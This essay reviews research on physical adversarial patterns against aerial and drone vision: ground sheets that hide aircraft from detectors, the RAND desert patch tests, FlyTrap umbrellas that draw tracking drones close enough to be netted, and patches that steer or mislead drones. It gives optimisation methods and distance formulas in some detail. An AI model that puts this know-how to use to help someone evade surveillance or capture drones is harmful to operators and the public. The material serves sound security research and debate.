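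Better test images would help settle how far such results extend. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that existing public drone datasets mostly show vehicles from the side, with blurred roofs, and were compiled with little attention to altitude. They built a new dataset, EVD4UAV, to allow comparisons across altitudes.

### Patterns on the ground around the target

A detector's score for an object depends on the object's surroundings as well as its own pixels. Each layer of a typical network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the final score draws on a wide area of the image. Training reinforces the use of anything in that area that helps to predict the right boxes. Aircraft usually stand on pale concrete, often in rows, and cars stand on tarmac between painted lines, so a network can learn to treat concrete or tarmac as evidence of an aircraft or a car.

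The surroundings matter more when an object is small. In a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, a car covers about 90 pixels, and a border three metres wide around it covers about 820. A pattern on the border can hide the familiar surroundings and add features that lower the detector's score. The car remains in full view, but its 90 pixels may not be enough to keep the score above the threshold.

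When a camera points down, the background is the ground, and anyone with access to the site can lay something on it. Wang and colleagues wrote in their survey that an attacker cannot modify the background, and gave the sky as an example, but that applies to a camera pointed at the horizon. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a study of roof patches, cites earlier evidence that a patch in the background can suppress detection.

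Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, proposed parking the aircraft on top of the pattern to address a problem left by earlier studies. Patches work better when they are larger and closer to the target, but a large patch on an aircraft hides the aircraft itself, and a small one may be too small for a distant camera to capture. A sheet underneath can be as large as the aircraft and touch its whole outline without covering any of it.

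Computing the pattern required pictures of aircraft standing on it. Inserting the pattern beneath the aircraft in stored photographs was difficult because they have different shapes and face in different directions. The team therefore photographed a model aircraft, placed its image on the digital pattern, and pasted the combined picture next to each real aircraft. The program then adjusted only the pattern to lower the detector's scores for both the model and the real aircraft, so the finished pattern is designed to hide an aircraft standing on it and weaken the detection of others nearby.

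In *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack, 2023), the team extended the tests from four detectors to twenty. They used 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400, at which a 40-metre airliner is 10 centimetres long. They printed the patterns on an office laser printer, photographed the models and averaged each detector's confidence over all 18, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The table shows four of the detectors, each tested against patterns made for it. The patterns on and beside the aircraft are AP-PA patches.

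| Detector | No pattern | Pattern on the aircraft | Pattern beside it | Pattern under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Ten of the twenty detectors found none of the aircraft that stood on patterns made for them. The other ten had average confidences of 0.44 or less. The team also took photographs from different angles and in different light, and reported that no aircraft on a sheet scored above 0.2.

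The patches placed beside the aircraft worked well in stored images but lost nearly all their effect when printed. The sheets placed under the aircraft worked better in print than in the digital test, where YOLOv3 kept 75 per cent of its average precision. But the program used in the digital test had pasted the sheets next to the real aircraft, so the test did not measure how well a sheet hides an aircraft parked on it.

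Any brightly coloured sheet changes the surroundings, so the experiment needs a control. As a partial control, Lian and colleagues printed AP-PA patterns at the same size and put them in the same position. These barely changed the detector's output, which suggests that the content of the new pattern matters. A plain sheet would have shown how much of the effect comes from losing the usual background.

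The most striking results come from detectors that the designer had not used to make the pattern. A sheet computed for the smallest version of YOLOv5 hid all 18 models from seven other detectors, including YOLOv2 and RetinaNet. The paper's text reports that every average confidence in this test was below 0.208, but its full results show 0.391 for a medium-sized version of YOLOv5, which is still less than half the normal 0.904.

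How well a pattern works against other detectors depends heavily on the detector it was designed for. A sheet made for YOLOv2 hid every model from YOLOv2 but lowered YOLOv3's average confidence only from 0.90 to 0.88. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector gives the optimiser too little to learn from. An attacker who cannot test against the target detector would have to guess which detector to design the pattern for. All twenty detectors were also trained on the same dataset, DOTA, so they may share tendencies that a detector trained on other images would not have.

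The experiment used photographs of scale models, which cannot reproduce the haze, long distance or vibration that affect an airborne camera. A full-size version for a 40-metre airliner would need a sheet about 40 metres across. The experiment is strong evidence that detectors depend on the background, but much weaker evidence that the method could hide a real airliner.

### What this view predicts

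If detectors rely on context because overhead objects are small, a new detector should do so too. A ground pattern computed for a good stand-in detector should then work against one the designer has never seen. The fairest test would use a detector trained by other people on other images. If it found the aircraft, that would suggest the success across twenty detectors came from their shared training data. Patches on the target should transfer less well than ground patterns. In the AP-PA tests, Swin Transformer kept 86 per cent of its average precision against a patch made for YOLOv2, almost the same as the 89 per cent it kept under random noise.

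Greater height should not weaken the pattern's effect much at first, because the target and the pattern shrink together. The designer can also allow for some loss of detail. In most of the AP-PA tests, a pattern only 50 pixels across worked about as well as one 150 pixels across. Du and colleagues' patterns worked less well at the greater height. In sunlight, the ratio rose from 25 per cent at 40 metres to 51 per cent at 60 metres for the grey car, and from 29 to 75 per cent for the white car. The sites and patterns also differed, so height may not be the cause.

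From far enough away, a printed pattern becomes too small to see. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, a roof patch would be only a few pixels across and their strips would be less than one pixel wide. A 40-metre sheet under an airliner would still be 133 pixels across. On this view, a ground pattern could therefore hide a large aircraft from a satellite, but there is little reason to think that a poster could hide a car.

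As a drone moves, its viewing angle changes as well as its distance. A sheet on a flat roof should stay aligned with the roof, but a sheet on the ground shifts relative to an aircraft above it. To a camera 45 degrees from vertical, a wing five metres up appears displaced by five metres along the ground, so it covers a different part of the pattern. On this view, a large sheet should tolerate the shift, and the photographs of models from several angles are consistent with this. Du and colleagues' moving cars also remained hard to detect, but the team filmed them from the balcony, and the cars filmed from the drone were all parked.

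Movement also gives the detector more chances to find the object. Suppose a pattern hides an aircraft in 95 per cent of frames. If failures in different frames were independent, the aircraft would stay hidden through 100 frames, or four seconds of video at 25 frames per second, only 0.6 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because consecutive frames look much alike, so failures tend to cluster. The pattern has to work in every frame if a single detection raises an alert, but it can fail occasionally if the software waits for several detections in a row.

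## The case that the threat is overstated

Sceptics argue that printed patterns stop working once the camera moves, and that anyone who needs to hide a vehicle already has nets, sheds and tarpaulins. The first argument was originally about road signs, several years before researchers tested printed patches in the Californian desert.

### The stop-sign dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that earlier researchers had photographed each altered image from one short distance. A car approaching a stop sign sees it at many sizes and angles, so they expected a pattern computed for one view to fail in most others. They altered pictures of stop signs to make a YOLO detector miss them, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered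 signs but only 29 per cent of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, the pattern had almost no effect, as the detector found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones. However, it found so few unaltered signs at that distance that the pattern had little room to lower the detection rate.

The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If no one could, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

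Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirming that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by 0.2 per cent restored the right label. He then optimised the picture over many random scales and rotations, and the new version fooled the network across the whole range. This averaging over views later became standard for printed patterns. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars*, Ian Goodfellow of Google also objected, saying that the altered signs in the original test did "clearly interfere" with the detector. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the sceptical paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

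Athalye had fooled only a classifier, but in December 2017 the sceptics themselves reported fooling a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry optimised three stop-sign patterns on frames from videos of approaching signs. All three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when software inserted them into videos. When printed and put on a real sign, two of them worked only occasionally. The third, which was far more garish, hid the sign in a drive-by video, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind it had helped. Another team reported in Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that stickers hid a real stop sign from YOLO in almost every frame of a video.

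The claim that changing views defeat every pattern held for about five months. A narrower claim held up better, which is that a pattern that works from many viewpoints has to be large and conspicuous, and an attacker who can accept that could cover the sign with a bag instead.

### The desert test

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested whether patches would work in the harder conditions of overhead surveillance. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, California. The photographer recorded 22 sequences with and without patches, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The Jeep threw up dust and passed behind trees, and bright sun glinted off it.

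The study used four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on ordinary photographs and was useless on overhead images. The other three were trained further, one each on satellite images, pictures taken from aircraft, and drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. The patches were made with Lee and Kolter's method, which is meant to make the detector draw false boxes all over the patch and miss real objects nearby.

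Before printing anything, they inserted the patches into stored images. These are the mAP values for the larger of two patch sizes:

| Further training images | No patch | Random colours | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone, Humvee only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The Humvee detector's average recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch ruined precision mostly by adding false boxes, while the detector still drew a box around the Humvee. Recall here counts up to 100 boxes per image, so some of the boxes around Humvees may have had low scores. The patch therefore worked well as a decoy but hid the vehicle poorly, even before it was printed.

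For the main outdoor test, the team printed two patches on sheets of matt paper four feet square. They also tried smaller prints and fabric paper. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran all four detectors on the footage. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

To check for a simple mistake, the researchers photographed the prints close up with a phone. The detector drew many false boxes on the prints and none on a blank white wall. Patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The printed patterns could still mislead the detector up close, but not from the air.

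The team suspected that size was the cause. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size eliminated its effect. The satellite images had a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, so a patch 160 pixels wide would have been 48 metres wide on the ground. The printed sheet was about a fortieth of that width.

Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge their experiment's limits. They trained each detector for only one to eight hours on a single graphics processor and tuned none to the site. Their satellite detector scored 0.05 on a test where the organisers' basic model scored about 0.22. Some of their judgements were qualitative, and they tried one attack method with few variations. They defend using weak detectors by arguing that many real users will also adapt an existing model with limited resources. They suspect that far greater resources would not make the patches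 effective, but they call this conjecture and do not claim that every physical attack would fail.

### How much the desert result refutes

By a rough calculation, the patches appeared much smaller in the test than the 160 or 320 pixels across at which they were optimised. If the camera pointed straight down with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, a frame 1,920 pixels wide would cover about 170 metres of ground from 400 feet, and a four-foot sheet would be about 14 pixels across.

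Averaging over different sizes is the usual remedy, but Hartnett and colleagues used it for only one patch. They varied its scale between half and double, which made no noticeable difference. The resulting sizes, 80 to 320 pixels, never came close to 14, so this result is not evidence against the remedy.

The choice of loss matters too. The team acknowledges that a patch that generates false boxes is not a practical way to hide a Jeep, because the boxes would still mark its position. Du and colleagues did weaken detection outdoors, but they lowered the objectness score instead, used photographs of their own test sites and filmed from half the height or less.

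The desert test is therefore strong evidence against expecting a patch made for one size to work at another. It is much weaker evidence against a pattern designed to hide a vehicle at the size the camera will record. A sceptic can fairly reply that an attacker rarely knows that size in advance, because the other side chooses the aircraft, the lens and the height.

The failure may also not have been complete. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for military readers by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same filming and says that patches did disturb the detectors at low altitude. At 100 feet, for example, two detectors split the Jeep into two objects. The effect disappeared above roughly that height, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The two accounts may differ because the paper looked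 for a particular kind of error, false boxes inside the patch and missed objects around it. In either case the Jeep was not hidden, since two boxes on a vehicle still reveal its location.

### What an attacker must know, build and place

In the RAND report's scenario, one side, Red, hides a valuable asset from another, Blue, which searches for it with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Blue's software scans everything, and people review only what it finds.

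Red first has to learn something about Blue's model. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues attacked a small classifier that labelled 73 per cent of its test pictures correctly. Red cut this to 8 per cent with full knowledge of the model, and to 18 per cent without the model's design or training data. The second result fits poorly with the report's main finding that such attacks require a lot of knowledge. However, the experiment altered every pixel of tiny stored pictures, and the researchers suspect that Red did so well because its own training pictures closely resembled Blue's. An army photographing different terrain with a different camera would find it harder to build a stand-in model.

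The stronger part of their argument is that the pattern is hard to build and place. They estimate that against long-range surveillance, Red would need patterns at least as large as football fields, which would be practical only for fixed or rarely moved targets. Red also can't control the angle or scale of Blue's images, and Blue can weaken the attack further by enlarging and shrinking each image before running the detector.

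Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. The calculation treats every frame as independent, so the real gaps between detections would probably be longer.

A printed pattern does nothing to radar or radio interception, so Blue can check what its cameras show against those sensors. This helps only if the software combines the sensors' findings sensibly. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her earlier positions each time.

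### Whether something easier would do

Both RAND publications rely on an argument from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They examined more than fifty papers on defending networks against small changes to an image. Nearly all the papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to work within these limits and found no compelling example.

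Their best-known example is an attack on a stop sign. Designing a subtle pattern to fool a self-driving car takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual software. Knocking the sign over requires no expertise or printer, and it works in any light and from any angle. They argue that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, research on the harder way may not address what matters for security.

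Garish patches escape part of this criticism, because their designers do not assume that the attacker must be subtle. But the attacker may still have better options. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder at a guarded entrance with face recognition would prefer a good disguise, which fooled the guard as well, to patterned spectacles that fooled only the software. By the same reasoning, someone hiding a lorry should prefer a shed or a net, which can also hide it from an analyst looking at the picture.

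Gilmer and colleagues describe real attackers, including spammers who design images to get past filters and people who crop or re-film a boxing match to stream it illegally. These attackers cannot simply cover up the advertisement or the fight, because viewers still have to see it. Some targets viewed from above cannot be covered either, because they have to move. A delivery van cannot make its rounds under a net, and a shed cannot hide a person who is walking across a field.

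The comparison between patches and nets also rests more on argument than measurement. Hartnett and colleagues write that a patch deserves attention only if it does about as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys, but they did not test any. Zhang and colleagues' only direct comparison with cruder methods involved sound, not cameras. Software that identified speakers from recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent with an optimised disturbance, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The crude methods worked much better, but the optimised attack had been designed to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech.

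### Government tests since 2022

There seems to be no published government field test of printed patterns against overhead cameras since these RAND studies. The closest is TORVICE, a trial that Australia, Britain and the United States held in South Australia in September and October 2023. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes attacks on robotic ground vehicles using electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation. Janes (2024), a defence publisher, says the trial focused mainly on these three. Neither account mentions printed patterns. These attacks fit the sceptics' view of what a capable opponent would use, though the trial was about ground vehicles and their communications, not detection from the air.

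DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states in its programme summary *SABER* that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. Sceptics can cite this, but DARPA concludes that the risk to battlefield systems is "largely unknown". The SABER programme is meant to assess that risk by building a team that attacks military systems as an enemy would. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan was to spend nine months on ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones.

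The programme's design should allow a fairer test than the one in the desert. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) requires the team to consider several sensors, including a drone's colour and thermal cameras, and allows for different levels of inside information. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests, but it reported no results.

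### What sceptics should expect to find

If the sceptics are right, a printed pattern that works at 30 metres should quickly lose its effect as the drone climbs, and averaging over more sizes should not prevent this. A null result with printed decals in 2026 fits this view. Where a pattern does reduce detection, a plain tarpaulin of the same size should reduce it nearly as much. SABER's attackers, free to choose their methods, should do more damage with jamming, lasers and network intrusion than with printed sheets.

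If the threat is overstated, armies would be expected to keep buying nets and decoys. That prediction is hard to check, because an army with a working pattern would have good reason to keep it secret.

The sceptics' case would be much weaker if a printed pattern hid a vehicle throughout a flight at 120 metres and a plain sheet did not. It is already weaker for a drone that follows one person at close range.

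## The case that a drone's tracking and steering are easier to mislead

Both sides have so far discussed software that searches images for objects. Some drones also use camera images to steer, and a printed pattern may be more likely to mislead them. These drones fly close to the people they follow, so the pattern fills more of the image. The software's mistakes also affect where the drone flies. If a pattern makes it fly closer, the camera then records the pattern in more detail.

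A camera records much more detail at close range. By the rough calculation for the desert test, a four-foot sheet was about 14 pixels across from 400 feet. The same camera would record it at about 140 pixels across from 12 metres and about 460 from 3.6 metres. The person being followed can also turn the pattern towards the camera, which isn't possible with a sheet on a car roof.

The attacker's task is also different because a tracker settles on a single box. The pattern only has to produce one confident box of the wrong size or in the wrong place, rather than suppress many boxes. The mistake also tends to last. Xie and colleagues explain that a tracker looks for its target only in an area around the last box, and that a smaller box means a smaller search area. Once the box has shrunk onto part of a pattern, the tracker may no longer search the area where the rest of the person is. The sceptics'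 calculation therefore doesn't apply to trackers, because it treats every frame as a fresh chance to spot the target.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

FlyTrap, which Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is the fullest test of this idea. The team printed patterns on umbrellas. When the person being followed opens one and points it at the drone, the tracker's box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to restore the box to its original size.

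Earlier attacks tried to make the tracker lose its target. Xie and colleagues consider that a weaker outcome because the operator can select the person again. If the drone comes close enough, however, the person can catch it in a net or knock it down. That person might be a criminal avoiding the police or someone being followed by a stalker.

The final distance follows from the same camera geometry as in the example of the cyclist. A person of height H at distance d₀ appears fH/d₀ pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the tracker's box spans only a fraction r of an umbrella of width U, it measures r × fU/d pixels at distance d. The drone stops approaching when the two sizes are equal:

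r × fU/d = fH/d₀

Solving for d gives

final distance = (umbrella size / person size) × shrink ratio × starting distance

If the drone starts 12 metres away, the umbrella and the person are the same size, and the box shrinks to 0.3 of the umbrella's width, the drone stops 3.6 metres away (1 × 0.3 × 12).

Xie and colleagues define the shrink ratio by area, but their proof uses lengths, as the calculation here does. If the ratio were measured by area, a ratio of 0.3 would mean a box with sides 0.55 times as long as the umbrella's, and the drone would stop at 6.6 metres.

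The formula also implies that a plain umbrella could bring the drone closer. If the box moved from a person 1.7 metres tall to a whole umbrella 1.2 metres wide, the drone would come in from 12 metres to 8.5. A fair test of an optimised pattern therefore needs a plain umbrella as a control.

### Computing a pattern for an approaching camera

If the shrink ratio stays constant, the drone stops at a fixed distance. To bring the drone from 12 metres to half a metre, the ratio has to fall to about 0.04, so the pattern must have more effect as the camera gets closer.

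Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach during optimisation. They used a drone to film people opening umbrellas, then enlarged the images in steps to imitate the drone getting closer. At each step, the program draws the patterned umbrella in three dimensions, pastes it into the image and runs the tracker. The loss falls as the box gets closer to the size and position the designers want. It also falls as the tracker's confidence rises, because the controller ignores boxes that score too low. The program also varies the views and penalises abrupt colour changes, as it would for a detector. The designers can also add loss terms that help the false boxes pass consistency checks for implausible shapes and movements.

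Without simulating the camera's approach, the pattern computed for a tracker called MixFormer came to resemble a standing person, and the tracker's box locked onto that figure. With the approach simulated, the pattern had a layered structure that kept shrinking the box as the camera moved closer. The difference also appeared when the team filmed printed umbrellas with a phone at various distances. The shrink ratio fell at close range for patterns computed with the simulated approach, but barely changed for the others.

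### How much the optimised pattern adds

The team first tested four trackers on stored video, knowing the internals of each. One, MixFormer, is a recent design that needs more computing power. The other three are versions of SiamRPN, an older and faster tracker, each built on a different image-recognition network.

A frame counted as a success if the false box lay entirely within the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. The team varied the limits on size and confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the success rates. Because some of these limits are very strict, a score of 50 per cent does not mean that the pattern fooled the tracker in half the frames.

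The comparison was an umbrella with a photograph of the target on it, at the size that worked best. Anyone could try this without knowing how the tracker works. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Tracker | Photograph of the target | Pattern without simulated approach | Pattern with simulated approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3 | 42.0 | 78.7 |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 37.2 | 17.0 | 35.6 |
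| SiamRPN (ResNet) | 24.9 | 44.3 | 50.8 |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | 35.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| Average | 36.0 | 33.9 | 53.6 |

The patterns computed with a simulated approach did better than the photograph, averaging 53.6 per cent against 36.0. The other optimised patterns did slightly worse than the photograph, so optimisation alone was not enough to beat it. On the AlexNet version of SiamRPN, the photograph did better than both kinds of pattern, although Xie and colleagues say their patterns consistently beat it.

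The team computed the patterns from videos of two people in two places, then tested them on two other people in two other places. The optimised patterns scored 34.0 per cent in this test, against 12.6 per cent for photographs. This comparison puts the photographs at a disadvantage because they showed someone other than the person being followed. People using photographs of themselves would know their own appearance but might not know where a drone would find them, so a test with the same people in new places is more realistic. In that test, the patterns still scored higher, at 61.8 per cent against 27.3 per cent for the photographs.

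### From a carried drone to real flights

The team then built a drone with a tracker they knew and tested printed umbrellas against it. For safety, the drone never took off. Instead, someone carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size, which gave the distance at which the drone would be expected to stop in flight.

The headline success rate of 100 per cent depends on how close the drone had to come for a trial to count as a success. The team used three limits: 9 metres for catching it with a net, 6 metres for shining light at its cameras, and half a metre for a crash. They tested each of the six umbrellas from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, so in some trials the drone was already within 9 metres before the attack began. Every trial succeeded at the 9-metre limit, and only one failed at 6 metres.

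The test was much harder at half a metre. The two umbrellas whose patterns were computed by simulating the drone's approach each succeeded in all seven trials, while the four computed without that simulation failed every time. This is good evidence that a pattern can keep working as the camera closes in. It is weaker evidence about flight, because the drone was carried and so was not subject to wind or to delays in its own controls.

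The team flew three consumer drones whose trackers they did not know: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Each made ten flights. The table shows how often each drone came within a given distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

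A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the tracking box locking onto a small part of the umbrella. At the time, the drone was flying forwards at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, so the false box probably caused it to approach.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's output. Starting closer must also have made them easier to crash. If the umbrella and the person are the same size, the tracker's box has to shrink to a quarter of the umbrella's width to bring a drone from 2 metres to half a metre, but to a twenty-fourth to bring it there from 12 metres. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because the box only had to shrink by half to bring the Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres, and this happened in just three of its ten flights. The rates are also rough, because each drone made only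 ten flights. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

Only the umbrella with the human-shaped pattern worked on these drones. In the stored videos, it had also transferred best to trackers it was not computed for, with an average score of 18.2 per cent. In that test, patterns without a simulated approach averaged 13.1 per cent, and those with it averaged 4.0 per cent. The simulated approach, which made the attack so strong against a known tracker, therefore seems to make it weaker against an unknown one.

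A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, which partly answers the sceptics' argument that something simpler would work as well. Another optimised umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed, so that range alone doesn't explain the result.

However, the team did not report the most important comparison, which is flying the drones against a printed photograph. The successful pattern looks like a person, and in the stored videos it scored slightly lower against MixFormer than a photograph did, so a picture of a person might have drawn in the commercial drones just as well. The flights show that a printed umbrella can bring a commercial drone dangerously close, but an attacker may not need an optimised pattern to do it.

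The umbrella also seems to attract little suspicion. The team surveyed 200 people in the United States, and 78.6 per cent saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella on a dry day. Only 5.9 per cent found the patterned umbrella suspicious when shown it alongside eight ordinary ones. The sceptics' point that robust patterns are garish therefore matters less here, though a survey cannot show whether a pilot watching the video would notice that the box had shrunk.

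The team told the manufacturers about the weakness before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed this to Military.com but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not intended for military purposes.

### Patches carried by a second drone

A person with an umbrella can't control where a drone goes after it reaches them. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed attaching a patch to a second drone. The second drone could place the patch anywhere in the first drone's view and so lead the first drone along a chosen path.

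Researchers have targeted PULP-Frontnet, a small network for a miniature drone called the Crazyflie. From a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels, it estimates how far away a person is, how far to the side, how high and which way they are facing, rather than drawing a box around them. The drone uses the estimate to keep the person in the middle of its view, so an attacker who controls the estimate can steer the drone.

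The position of the patch in the image matters as well as its content. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore optimised both, by minimising

loss = average over images of Σ ‖ pₖ − F(image with patch P at Tₖ) ‖

Here pₖ is one of the false positions the attacker wants the network to output, and F is the network's estimate. P is the patch, and Tₖ is the size and location it needs in the image to produce pₖ. The sum covers all the false positions. A single patch can then produce several false estimates, depending on where it appears in the image. For example, it can make the network place a person on the left when it appears in one part of the image and on the right when it appears in another. The researchers did not let the patch rotate, because an ordinary drone cannot hold itself at a chosen tilt.

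The simplest method adjusts the patch and its placements together, in small steps that lower the loss. It can get stuck with a poor placement when a much better one exists elsewhere in the image. A hybrid method starts the same way, then also tries random placements and keeps the best. On stored images, the hybrid method's error was 42 per cent lower, but its search took about 30 times as long.

One patch worked well for up to four false positions. Some positions, such as those far above or below the camera, were harder to produce because the training data showed few people there. An attacker can most easily make the network produce outputs it learned in training.

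The researchers also found that starting the optimisation from a picture of a face helped, even though the finished patches did not look human. The evidence is thin. Three different faces led to final errors of 0.024, 0.040 and 0.052, compared with 0.053 for random noise and 0.099 for a white square. All three faces clearly did better than the white square, but one barely improved on noise.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues optimised several patches at once in a second paper, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). The attacking drone can carry them on different sides and turn to show the one it needs. Three patches reduced the error substantially compared with one, but five brought little further gain.

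This time the hybrid method's advantage over the simpler one shrank to 14 per cent. On the reduced-precision version of the network, which runs on the actual drone, the simpler method did best, with an error of 0.046. A patch fixed at randomly chosen placements left an error of 0.162, so optimising the placement still helped.

The team then flew two real drones, with two printed patches and five false positions. The attacker's software used the positions of both drones to choose a patch and decide where to show it. The aim was to lead the victim along a smooth curve that went no more than half a metre to either side of its centre. The researchers measured the victim's average distance from this path in three situations:

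- 0.57 metres when it followed a person and there was no attacker
- 0.47 metres with the attacker and no person
- 0.34 metres with both

These differences are small compared with the variation within each flight, which had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 metres. A drone that hovered at the centre of the path would never have been more than half a metre from where the attacker wanted it. The best result was also partly luck, because in the second half of that flight the person distracted the drone from the attacker, and the person's movements happened to bring it closer to the intended path.

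Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the large errors to drag from the patches, which kept the attacking drone from moving fast. The flights show that a patch can divert a real drone's tracking from a person, but with far less than the full control that the first paper said an attacker would ultimately gain.

### False estimates of the drone's own movement

Even when a drone is not following anyone, it can depend on its camera to estimate its position. Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved by comparing successive images, and drones can use it where satellite positioning is poor, such as between tall buildings. The software calculates position by adding up these small movements, so errors build up. If the estimate is off by 10 centimetres for every metre travelled, always in the same direction, it is off by a metre after 10 metres.

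In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (2022), Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues tried to increase this drift with a pattern on the side of a building. They worked in a simulated city with TartanVO, an odometry network whose internals they knew. The pattern was 30 metres square and filled 22 per cent of the image on average. They adjusted it to increase the gap between the drone's estimated and true positions over whole routes, because an error from one pair of images might be cancelled out by an error from the next.

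After 10 metres on routes that the program had not used, the estimate was wrong by 61 per cent of the distance travelled, compared with about 26 per cent without the pattern. Patches of random colours slightly reduced the error, so the content of the pattern caused the increase.

The effect weakened quickly as the pattern got smaller. With a pattern 22.5 metres across, the drift was 48 per cent. At 18.75 metres it was 31 per cent, only a fifth more than without any pattern. An attacker would therefore need to control most of a large wall, and the drone would have to fly past with the wall in view.

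The closed-loop test gives little support to the claim that feedback makes these attacks worse. A simple navigation program used the odometry's estimates to steer the simulated drone towards a target over routes of 45 metres. The drift reached 71 per cent with the pattern and about 63 per cent without it, so most of the error came from the navigation system itself. Nemcovsky and colleagues had computed the pattern on short routes where its effect on the estimates did not change the flight path. A pattern computed with the feedback included might work better, as FlyTrap's did, but they did not test one.

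They also used a small DJI Tello drone to record video in an indoor arena, then inserted the pattern into the recorded frames. On new routes, the drift was 19 per cent after 1.56 metres, compared with about 15 per cent without the pattern, an extra error of about 6 centimetres. The pattern covered only 9 per cent of the image, so a larger one might have had more effect, but the result is weak evidence that anyone could steer a real drone off course.

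In *DAP* (2025), Zhang and Mori used a pattern whose content moves steadily in one direction to mislead odometry that tracks distinctive points from frame to frame. If the points on a screen drift left, such software can mistake this for the camera moving right. They report serious errors, but again in simulation.

### Range, knowledge of the model and other sensors

FlyTrap's results apply to drones that follow people at close range. Consumer models typically do this within about 20 metres, and all the video used to compute the patterns came from within that distance. Some umbrellas still worked at 30 to 40 metres in the phone recordings. The person also has to aim the umbrella. In simulation, the effect persisted when the aim was off by 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30 degrees, an error that someone watching a nearby drone could easily avoid.

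A police drone may stay much further away. Xie and colleagues cite a model with a 65-times zoom that can read number plates from about 250 metres. The zoom might also give the drone's tracker a detailed view of the pattern, so distance alone would not protect the drone. But with a shrink ratio of 0.3 and an umbrella as large as the person, the drone would still stop 75 metres away, far out of reach of a net. The person might also never notice the drone.

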